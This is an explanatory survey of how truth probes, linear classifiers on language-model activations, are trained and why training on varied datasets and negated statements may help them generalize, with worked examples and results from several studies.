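# Training truth probes on varied data so that they generalize to unseen datasets

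## What is a truth probe, and when does it count as general?

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and estimates whether a piece of text is true. Researchers build truth probes because a model's output does not reliably reflect the information inside the model. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found cases where a model encoded the right answer but repeatedly generated a wrong one. A dependable probe would check for such errors using little compute.

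Training a probe to separate true from false statements on one dataset is fairly easy, but the same probe often fails on another dataset. One proposed remedy is to train on many different datasets, or on affirmative and negated statements together. Researchers disagree about how well this works, partly because studies use "truth", "task" and "generalize" in different senses.

Researchers probed models for other properties before they probed them for truth. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this decade-old family of methods, in which researchers train a classifier on a model's activations to predict some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech. Belinkov's main caution, which also applies to truth probes, is that a high score means the activations carry information correlated with the property, but not necessarily that the model uses that information.

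### Activations and the last token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation at that layer and token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 activations, and a typical probe takes only one of them as input.

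A truth probe usually uses the activation at the last token. In these models, a token's activation can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last position can reflect the whole sentence. To test which positions hold the information, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the true claim that Toronto is in Canada, and saved the activations. They then ran the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto, substituted one saved activation at a time, and measured how far the model's prediction moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The effect was strong at the city name, at the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the very end of the prompt. They trained their probes on the activations at the full stop.

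For long answers, the last token is a worse choice than the tokens that hold the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. By using those tokens instead, Orgad and colleagues raised the score of a probe on Mistral-7b-instruct from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Linear probes and their hyperplanes

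Most truth probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$\text{score}(h) = \theta^\top h + b$$

A positive score means "true" and a negative score means "false". The weight vector $\theta$ is the truth direction. The points where the score is zero form a flat boundary perpendicular to $\theta$, which would be a line in two dimensions. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this boundary the truthfulness hyperplane.

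More flexible probes seem to do little better than linear ones. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), linear probes and small neural networks scored within 0.01 of each other in all 12 comparisons, and in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), neural networks did worse than linear probes. Flexible probes can also memorize their training examples more easily, a risk that Belinkov discusses.

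There are several ways to find $\theta$. A logistic-regression probe starts from $N$ activations $h_i$ with labels $y_i$, equal to $+1$ for true items and $-1$ for false ones. Writing $s_i$ for $\text{score}(h_i)$, it chooses $\theta$ and $b$ to minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\bigl(1+\exp(-y_i s_i)\bigr)+\lambda\|\theta\|^2$$

An item whose score is far from zero adds almost nothing to the sum if the sign is right and a lot if it is wrong. The last term penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

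A mass-mean probe involves no optimization. It takes the average activation of the true items, $\mu^+$, and subtracts the average of the false ones:

$$\theta_{\text{mm}}=\mu^+-\mu^-$$

Mass-mean probing and logistic regression can disagree even on clean data. Suppose activations have only two numbers. Truth adds $(1,0)$, falsehood adds $(-1,0)$, and another feature adds $c\,(1,1)$, where $c$ varies from item to item, averages zero and is independent of truth. Averaging removes this feature, so the mass-mean direction is $(2,0)$, which lies along the truth axis. Logistic regression instead moves towards $(1,-1)$, because that direction cancels the feature and separates every training item. It classifies new data of the same kind better, but it no longer lies along the truth axis. Marks and Tegmark make a similar argument for mass-mean probes. When the test items come from the same distribution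 as the training items, they correct the probe by scoring with $\theta_{\text{mm}}^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means. For other datasets they use the uncorrected direction.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no truth labels. CCS pairs each question with both "Yes" and "No" as answers and looks for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities adding up to 1. A second term in its loss rules out the trivial solution of giving both versions 0.5.

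### True statements and correct answers

The literature often merges two different targets. One is the truth of a statement that the researcher supplies, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." The label depends only on the world, so it is the same for every model. Marks and Tegmark study only this target. They explicitly exclude question answering and treat "What country is Paris in? France" as having no truth value.

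The other target is the correctness of an answer that the model produced. Orgad and colleagues let the model answer a question freely, compare its answer with a reference answer, and label the activation accordingly. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, do much the same but use a second language model to judge the answer. Because one model can correctly answer a question that another gets wrong, the labels depend on the model, and each model has its own dataset.

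Answer correctness is also correlated with other things, most obviously the difficulty of the question. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on the activation at the end of the question, before Mistral-7b-instruct began its answer, and it still scored 0.76 on TriviaQA. The probe could not have been using a finished answer. They suggest that it picks up the model's general ability to answer the question.

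Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the correctness of an answer from the model's opinion of it. Lu sampled answers to mathematics and film questions from four models, then asked each model in a separate turn whether its answer was correct. Lu then selected wrong answers that the model confidently endorsed and right answers that it confidently rejected. Mass-mean probes built from correctness labels alone in one subject were tested on the other, in both directions. In all eight comparisons, the probes ranked the wrong but endorsed answers above the right but rejected ones. This shows that a probe can carry over to a new dataset by tracking something other than correctness. Because Lu deliberately selected these conflicts, the result does not show how often they occur in practice.

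Some studies fall between the two targets. Liu and colleagues refer to the model's correct and incorrect "outputs", but their wrong answers come from the datasets' own wrong options, from altered data or from GPT models. Their probes classify supplied text in a question-and-answer format, which is closer to statement truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) links the targets directly by applying probes for factual statements to question answering, including answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B. The difference between the targets still matters when results conflict. The best-known negative findings, from Orgad and colleagues and from Azizian and colleagues, concern answers that the model generated, while the encouraging findings of Marks and Tegmark concern short, clear statements, so these results could all be right.

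### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of items the probe classifies correctly. With equal numbers of true and false items, guessing gives 50%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random true item scores above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0.

Accuracy and AUROC can differ greatly on a new dataset. If all the true items score between 5 and 6 and all the false ones between 3 and 4, the ranking is perfect and AUROC is 1. But every score is above zero, so the probe classifies every item as true, and its accuracy is 50% if half the items are true. The direction still separates true items from false ones, but the boundary is in the wrong place. Low accuracy on a new dataset is therefore weaker evidence against a shared truth direction than low AUROC.

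A probe's score also depends on how inverted rankings are counted. Orgad and colleagues report the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, whichever is larger, so a probe that ranks everything backwards gets a perfect score. This is a sensible test of whether any signal carries over, but a poor guide to whether the probe is usable, because a user can't know in advance to flip its output. Probes trained on affirmative statements can invert in this way, scoring near 0 on the negated versions.

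### From new examples to new tasks

How well a test score measures a probe's generality depends on the probe's training data. Liu and colleagues distinguish three tests, which the table applies to SciQ, a dataset of science exam questions. A "task" here is a group of similar datasets. SciQ belongs to the task of short-answer question answering without a reference text, along with TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which consists of questions people typed into Google.

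| Test | Training data when SciQ is the test | What is new to the probe |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain (weakest) | Includes other SciQ questions | The individual examples |
| Cross-domain | Includes TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but no SciQ | The dataset |
| Cross-task (strongest) | Includes no dataset from this task | The whole task |

Only the cross-domain and cross-task tests measure generalization to unseen datasets. A probe can score well in-domain by relying on some peculiarity of SciQ that the test questions share.

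Whether a dataset counts as a new task depends partly on how a study defines its tasks. Azizian and colleagues call each of their seven datasets a task, so moving a probe from Natural Questions to TriviaQA counts as cross-task in their study, whereas Liu and colleagues put both datasets in one task. Even so, the cross-task test of Liu and colleagues is not fully separate from its training data. One of their training tasks is long-answer question answering, and they built its datasets by having GPT-4 rewrite the short answers of Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which are both test datasets. It helps to check what a probe was trained on before giving much weight to the word "cross-task".

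### A probe that works on one dataset

TruthfulQA is a popular benchmark made of questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. Liu and colleagues trained probes on it alone, using activations from LLaMA2-7b-chat, and then tested them on eight datasets of question answering, summarization and sentence completion. They compared the probes with fine-tuning the whole model to judge answers, again on TruthfulQA alone, and with asking the unmodified model whether the answer was correct.

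| Method | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Average accuracy on eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic-regression probe | 82.28% | 54.44% |
| Mass-mean probe | 77.08% | 50.71% |
| Fine-tuned model | 79.50% | 56.51% |
| Asking the model | 62.96% | 63.31% |

The logistic-regression probe beat asking the model by almost 20 points on TruthfulQA but lost to it by about 9 points on average on the other datasets. The probe was still ahead on Natural Questions and on Story Cloze, a story-completion dataset. On SciQ it scored 51.25%, while asking the model scored 82.25%. A lack of knowledge cannot explain the probe's failure on SciQ, because the model could tell right answers from wrong ones when asked. The simplicity of a linear probe does not look like the main cause either, since fine-tuning the whole model on the same data led to almost as large a drop.

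That leaves two possible explanations. The first is that the probe learned features that happen to go with correct answers in TruthfulQA but mean little elsewhere. A shared truth signal may still exist in the activations, but training on a single dataset did not favor it over those features. The second is that there is no shared signal. Orgad and colleagues lean this way and describe truthfulness in models as "skill-specific". *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) offers some geometric support. It compares correctness directions from TruthfulQA and two sets of exam questions in five models, and no pair has a cosine similarity above 0.31, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

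However, a single direction can separate true from false in two datasets even when probes trained on each one are perpendicular and transfer poorly, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) points out. For example, one dataset might have its true items at $(1,1)$ and its false items at $(-1,-1)$, while another has true items at $(1,-1)$ and false items at $(-1,1)$. Mass-mean probes for the two datasets are perpendicular, and each is useless on the other dataset, yet the direction $(1,0)$ separates true from false in both. Training a probe on both datasets together recovers this direction, which can't be identified from either dataset alone.

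The readings therefore predict different results from training on varied data. If single-dataset probes fail because of quirks in their training data, a good mixture of datasets should raise scores on datasets outside the mixture. Liu and colleagues report this result for their collection of about forty datasets. If no shared signal exists, a mixture can help only with the datasets it contains and others very similar to them.

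## Why might varied training data make a probe more general?

Varied training data could help because many features that correlate with truth in one dataset should not correlate with it in the same way in every other dataset. Marks and Tegmark make this argument using two datasets and two features. The feature $f^+$ correlates with truth in both datasets, while $f^-$ correlates with truth in the first and with falsehood in the second. Since both features correlate with truth in the first dataset, a probe trained on it alone may rely on whichever is stronger. When a probe is trained on both datasets, the contributions of $f^-$ have opposite signs and cancel.

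Their example of $f^-$ is close association, such as the link between "Beijing" and "China". The link is present in both the true statement "The city of Beijing is in China" and the false statement "The city of Beijing is not in China", so it goes with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. The probability of the text behaves in much the same way. The log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives a statement has a correlation of 0.85 with its truth across their statements about cities, and −0.63 across the negated versions. A probe that relied on such a feature would rank false negated statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Poulis and colleagues found this reversal in layers 4 to 10 with probes trained only on affirmative statements.

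Association and text probability are nuisance features: properties other than truth that correlate with the truth label in some datasets.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have one truth coordinate and one nuisance coordinate. In every dataset, true items average 1 higher than false items on the truth coordinate. On the nuisance coordinate, this gap is equally likely to be +2 or −2 in each dataset.

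A mass-mean probe trained on one dataset with a nuisance gap of +2 has the direction $(1, 2)$. On a new dataset with a nuisance gap of −2, the probe scores false items higher than true items by 3 on average, because the mean score of true items minus that of false items is $1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot(-2) = -3$.

Now train the probe on $k$ datasets of equal size. Its direction is $(1, w)$, where $w$ is the average of $k$ numbers that are each +2 or −2. An average of $k$ random signs typically has size $1/\sqrt{k}$, so $w$ is typically about $2/\sqrt{k}$ in one direction or the other. On a new dataset whose nuisance gap has the opposite sign to $w$, the score gap is

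$$1 - 2\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{k}} = 1-\frac{4}{\sqrt{k}}$$

| Training datasets ($k$) | Typical nuisance weight | Score gap if the nuisance reverses | Score gap if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 40 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

In this example, variety makes the score gap more consistent but doesn't raise its average, which is 1 across the last two columns in every row. This consistency prevents the worst failures but also loses some easy successes. A probe trained on one dataset could therefore beat a broadly trained probe on a new dataset that shares the first dataset's nuisance.

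Random variety is also slow, taking 16 datasets to reach zero. Deliberately pairing a dataset that has a gap of +2 with one that has a gap of −2 cancels the nuisance exactly, using just two datasets. This is the argument for training on statements together with their negations, although doing so cancels only the features that negation reverses.

Real activations probably contain many nuisance features. If there are $d$ of them, each with its own random signs, their combined effect on a new random dataset is typically $4\sqrt{d/k}$. This is smaller than the truth gap of 1 only when $k > 16d$, so ten such features would require more than 160 datasets.

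More examples from the same dataset don't help with this, because they give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction, $(1, 2)$. A larger sample does shrink accidental correlations, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ examples, but a correlation that holds throughout the dataset remains no matter how many examples are added.

### Nuisance features that never cancel

The nuisance weights cancel only if the nuisance gap changes sign between training datasets. If the gap is +2 in every training dataset, the nuisance weight is 2 whether there is one dataset or a thousand, and the score gap on a dataset where the nuisance gap is −2 stays at −3.

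A nuisance can invert the probe on new datasets even if it agrees with truth in only most of the training datasets. If the nuisance gap is $+2$ in a fraction $p$ of the datasets and $-2$ in the rest, its weight approaches $2(2p-1)$ as datasets accumulate, and the score gap on a reversed dataset approaches $1-4(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is above 62.5%. A nuisance that goes with truth in two thirds of all datasets would therefore still leave the probe inverted on the reversed ones, however many datasets the researcher added.

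Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because their statements are simple and uncontroversial. Adding a dataset of popular misconceptions, such as TruthfulQA, could change that, but adding more datasets of capitals and translations would not. A probe might also track the model's assessment of its own answer instead of truth, as Lu's probes did across subjects. It therefore seems more useful to look at which correlations a new dataset breaks than to count datasets.

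### Mass-mean and logistic-regression probes

A mass-mean probe uses only the difference between the average true and false activations, $\theta_{\text{mm}}$, while logistic regression also depends on how much activations vary around those averages. Marks and Tegmark prove that if true and false activations follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, logistic regression on unlimited data finds a direction proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\theta_{\text{mm}}$. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, each weight is proportional to the difference in that coordinate divided by its variance.

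To see the effect, take a truth coordinate with a gap of 1 and a variance of 1, and add one of two nuisances.

| Nuisance | Gap | Variance | Mass-mean weight | Logistic-regression weight | Mass-mean score gap after reversal | Logistic-regression score gap after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large but noisy | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | −3 | 0 |
| Small but consistent | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.96 | −3 |

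The large, noisy nuisance harms the mass-mean probe more than it harms logistic regression, while the small, consistent one barely affects the mass-mean probe but makes logistic regression fail, so neither method is safer in general. Under this formula, varied data helps logistic regression in two ways, because a nuisance that changes sign between datasets has a smaller average gap and a larger variance within each class.

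Regularization, the penalty on large weights, moves a probe between these two behaviors. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show this for probes that predict a number by least squares. Along each principal component of the activations, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance}+\lambda/n}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $n$ the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction with almost no variance can get a huge weight from a tiny accidental covariance. With a very strong penalty the variance hardly matters, and the probe approaches the covariance direction. For true/false labels, that is the mass-mean direction.

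They tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. The unregularized probe fitted the years best. But when they replaced a person's activation along that probe's direction with the value from someone born in another decade, the model's prediction moved no closer to that decade than with no intervention. The mean squared error was 13.7 in both cases, compared with 7.1 for a well-chosen regularized probe. This is only indirect evidence about transfer between truth datasets, because the experiment used birth years and measured the effect on outputs. For truth probes, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that which features get the largest logistic-regression weights depends heavily on the regularization setting.

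Logistic-regression and difference-in-means probes can still have similar directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the two methods' directions for honesty and finds an average cosine similarity of 0.94 in a Llama model and 0.80 in a Qwen model. It attributes the lower figure to greater overlap between honest and dishonest examples in Qwen.

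### Why researchers center each dataset

Datasets also differ in topic, length and format, all of which shift the average activation. Suppose two datasets of equal size are at +10 and −10 on a topic coordinate, and 80% of the items in the first are true but only 20% in the second. The average true item in the pooled data is then at $0.8\cdot 10+0.2\cdot(-10)=6$, and the average false item is at −6. A mass-mean probe would therefore give topic a weight of 12 and truth a weight of 1.

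Centering, or subtracting each dataset's average activation, reduces the topic weight to 0. It also reduces the truth weight to 0.64, because each dataset's average leans towards its more common label. Training on equal numbers of true and false items in every dataset avoids both problems.

The average activation in a new dataset can still differ enough from the training data to put the probe's boundary in the wrong place. Marks and Tegmark therefore center all their data and use probes without a constant term. To do the same, a user would need a batch of new items, about half of them true, which someone checking a single answer doesn't have.

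Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, adjust each dataset's mean and rescale its features so that every direction has a variance of 1. They then fit one linear classifier to all the datasets. On image-classification benchmarks, performance dropped when they left out the rescaling.

An experiment in the same paper tested whether the features or the classifier limit generalization. The researchers trained an image network on several domains, froze its features, and fitted a new linear classifier with extra data from the test domain. This classifier beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15%. The features already contained a direction that worked on the test domain, and the hard part was finding it without data from that domain. This is encouraging for truth probes, but the result depended on first fine-tuning the network on the training domains,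 whereas a truth probe usually reads a model that nobody has fine-tuned for the purpose.

### How many datasets does the theory require?

Machine-learning researchers call this problem domain generalization and each training dataset an environment. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes a setting much like the worked example. Some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while $d_e$ nuisance features have averages that change between environments. The paper studies invariant risk minimization (IRM), a training method meant to find features on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment.

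For linear models, invariant risk minimization (IRM) provably discards all the nuisance features under mild conditions if the number of environments $E$ is greater than the number of nuisance features $d_e$. If $E$ is $d_e$ or less and the nuisance averages are linearly independent, IRM's optimal solution still uses nuisance features. The proof assumes unlimited examples from each environment, so more examples can't make up for having too few environments.

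The threshold comes from counting equations. A combination of nuisance features looks invariant if it relates to the label in the same way in every training environment. This imposes one equation per environment on the combination's $d_e$ weights. Suppose two nuisance features have gaps of 3 and −1 in one dataset, and −1 and 3 in another. Each feature's gap changes sign between the datasets, but their sum has a gap of 2 in both. A mass-mean probe trained on both datasets gives each nuisance feature a weight of 1. If the gaps in a new dataset are −1 and −1, the probe's score gap there is $1-1-1=-1$. A third training dataset with gaps of −2 and −2 would have shown that the sum is not invariant.

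Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, with too few training environments, a predictor that uses only nuisance features can make fewer errors in those environments than the best predictor that ignores nuisance features. So high scores on the training datasets are not evidence that a probe has found truth.

Truth-probe researchers rarely use IRM and instead usually pool their datasets and minimize the average loss. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld et al., 2021) finds a similar limit for pooled training. If there are no more training environments than nuisance dimensions, then in some cases every linear classifier that exceeds a certain accuracy on all the training environments is wrong at least half the time when the nuisance features' correlation with the label reverses.

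Other methods need fewer environments. Chen and colleagues describe one for which the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of nuisance dimensions, $d_e$. It repeatedly discards directions along which the covariance of same-label items differs between environments. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) uses only class averages, and with $k$ classes it needs about $d_e/k+1$ environments. All these counts depend on the assumed model of the data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that in other settings, linear IRM can fail even with infinitely many environments.

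Forty datasets, about as many as Liu and colleagues collected, would meet the IRM threshold only if there were fewer than forty nuisance dimensions. A Llama-3.1-8B activation has 4,096 dimensions, so there could be many more. But the theory guards against a test dataset that reverses every nuisance at once, which an ordinary new dataset is unlikely to do. The theorems show why the number of distinct datasets matters, but they don't establish whether forty is enough in practice.

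*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) bounds the number of training datasets needed, and does so without a model of nuisance features. It assumes that one classifier does reasonably well on every dataset in some family, and that the training datasets are drawn at random from that family. The number needed is then at most on the order of $d\log(1/\alpha)$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifier is, and $\alpha$ is the margin between the error the researcher will accept and the best achievable error. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers has a VC dimension of about 4,096, so this guarantee is weak, though far fewer datasets can suffice if they resemble one another.

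Their method minimizes the error on the worst training dataset instead of the average error. They point out that a classifier with an average error of 25% could be perfect on three quarters of the datasets and always wrong on the rest. If a truth-probe study reports only an average, readers can't rule out this kind of failure.

### Why a model might have a shared truth signal

Dwork and colleagues assume that a classifier that works everywhere exists. Whether such a truth probe exists is disputed. A language model learns to predict text, so it isn't obvious why it would form a truth signal shared across datasets.

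Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that this is because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

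Evidence for this hypothesis comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the event mentions with a definite label were "certain-false", and two mentions in the same article were both "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because an accurate report that a merger did not happen contains a "false" event but no false statement.

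They then built a toy world to see whether co-occurrence alone could produce a truth direction. Each training sequence contains a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model can predict the second attribute better if it infers from the first pair whether the attributes are correct or random. With a very large set of attributes, the gain is the binary entropy of $\rho$, which is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

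A one-layer transformer learned to use this. It first memorized the correct attribute for each subject. The contributions of a subject and its attribute to the activation largely cancel when the two match, but leave a remainder when they don't. The remainders point in many directions, so no flat boundary separates true from false at this stage. Normalization then rescales every activation to a standard length. Suppose all activations share a fixed component of 1, and a mismatch adds a remainder of length 2 at right angles to it. After normalization to length 1, the fixed component is still 1 for true items but $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, for false ones, so a linear probe can separate them. Normalization also makes the model assign higher probability to its memorized answers after a true pair, which is how the signal improves prediction.

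When $\rho=0.99$ and every part of the model was trainable, memorization took fewer than 1,000 training batches, while the linear truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false went through the same two phases.

Ravfogel and colleagues also checked a prediction of the hypothesis in Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text. The model gave the correct completion of a factual sentence about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding the difference between the average true and false activations tended to raise the probability after false sentences. So the model does track something like the reliability of its context, but this doesn't show that it uses the toy mechanism.

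The toy model makes a linear truth signal plausible, but it is weaker evidence that the signal is shared across topics. In the English-sentence experiments, each model was trained on only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiments did not test transfer between kinds of fact. "True" in the toy world means only that a subject appears with its most frequent attribute, so such a signal could mark a widely repeated misconception as true. The toy world also has no negation. A signal that only compared subject with attribute would respond the same way to "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", which would make it another example of $f^-$.

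## Does training on affirmative and negated statements together help?

Inserting "not" into a statement reverses its truth value and changes little else, so negation is an easy way to check whether a probe relies on truth or on a nuisance feature. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used negation to test a kind of probe that had already transferred well between topics.

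Azaria and Mitchell had designed these probes in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They collected 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained small neural networks on five of these subjects and tested them on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers, and added a dataset of 10,000 statements about capitals. They then negated some of the scientific facts and company statements, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would be roughly 50% accurate.

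| Test set | Negated statements added to training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | None | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | None | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts | 550 about companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | None | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | None | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies | The negated facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

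Without negated training data, five of the six scores on negated statements were below 50%. A badly placed boundary alone would lower a probe's score to about 50% at worst, so a score of 37% means these probes partly reversed the ranking.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added negated statements about the other subject to the training data, along with the affirmative versions of the test statements. All six scores rose, by 1 to 23 points, but none passed 63%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in slightly different data. They accepted that more negated examples would probably produce better probes, but doubted that supervised training could rule out every such feature.

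The experiment tests affirmative training more than mixed training. When the test set was negated facts, the training data contained about 16,000 affirmative statements and 550 negated ones. Only about 3% of it was negated, which is far from the balanced pairing that would cancel a nuisance feature.

### Pairing each statement with its opposite

Marks and Tegmark compared probes trained on a single dataset with probes trained on a balanced pair, made up of that dataset and its opposite, in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They paired `cities`, which has statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", with `neg_cities`, which has the same statements negated with "not". They paired `larger_than`, which has statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", with `smaller_than`.

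The same logic applies to the number datasets, although they don't contain the word "not". A feature such as "the first number is larger" correlates with truth in `larger_than` and with falsehood in `smaller_than`, so training a probe on both should cancel out the correlation.

Average accuracy on datasets outside the training data rose for both pairs. With `cities`, most of the gain came from a single test set of negated statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'." The probe had learned to handle negation on a new topic. This is useful, but the researchers had added the same kind of sentence to the training data.

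The gain from adding `smaller_than` is better evidence that pairing removes nuisance features in general. The other datasets look nothing like number comparisons, so the probe can't have improved by learning their sentence form. For the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both number datasets scored above 95% on the affirmative Spanish statements with every probing method Marks and Tegmark used.

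Marks later commented that, in the 13B model, adding negated statements mostly helped with other negated statements and usually made transfer to affirmative datasets a bit worse. For example, a probe trained on `cities` alone did better on the affirmative Spanish statements than one trained on `cities` and `neg_cities`. Average accuracy can therefore rise while accuracy on ordinary affirmative text falls slightly, which matters to anyone who expects few negations.

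Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe on text probability alone, which is a nuisance feature. They used nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The probe was accurate on the affirmative Spanish statements, where truth and text probability have a 0.95 correlation. It did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative, such as the negated Spanish statements (−0.89). So a linear probe can easily learn a feature whose correlation with truth reverses under negation.

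### Does the model use the paired direction?

A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe has found. To test whether the models use it, Marks and Tegmark gave them Spanish translation statements, each followed by "This statement is:". They added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements, subtracted it from those of true statements, and measured how far the models' preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE" moved. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labeled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

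| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cities` | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| `cities` + `neg_cities` | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| `larger_than` | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| `larger_than` + `smaller_than` | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| `cities` | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
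| `cities` + `neg_cities` | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| `larger_than` | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| `larger_than` + `smaller_than` | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |

Pairing improved accuracy in every comparison for `cities`. For `larger_than`, it greatly reduced accuracy in the 13B model and made little difference in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark did not explain the drop, which surprised them because the paired probe classified the same Spanish statements more accurately than the unpaired one.

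One possible explanation is that cancellation improves the direction but shortens the vector. In the 13B model, `larger_than` and `smaller_than` separate true from false along opposite directions. Suppose the difference between true and false averages is $(1,3)$ in one dataset and $(1,-3)$ in the other, where the first coordinate represents truth. Each vector has a length of about 3.2, but their average is $(1,0)$, which has length 1. Classification depends only on the direction, so the paired probe does better. The intervention adds the vector itself, so it moves the activation less than a third as far.

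The 70B results fit this explanation. In the 70B model, the two datasets separate along a common direction, so there is little to cancel, and pairing changed the mass-mean results by no more than 0.02. Repeating the 13B intervention with both vectors scaled to the same length would test the explanation directly.

The intervention was also tested only on affirmative statements, where truth and text probability almost coincide. Even the mass-mean direction from the nonfactual text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. So some of the effect of an unpaired direction may come from its nuisance part, and we can't tell from this experiment whether a paired direction gives better control over negated statements.

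### Two truth directions instead of one

If pairing works by cancellation, it should be possible to separate what cancels from what remains. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, do this with a simple model of the activations. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The activation is then approximately

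$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the statement's topic. The general truth direction $t_G$ has the same sign for every true statement. The sign of the polarity-sensitive truth direction $t_P$ depends on both truth and polarity, so it separates true from false in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements.

To estimate the two directions, they subtract the topic average from each activation and then fit $t_G$ and $t_P$ by ordinary least squares, with the labels $\tau$ and $\tau p$ as inputs and the centered activation as the output.

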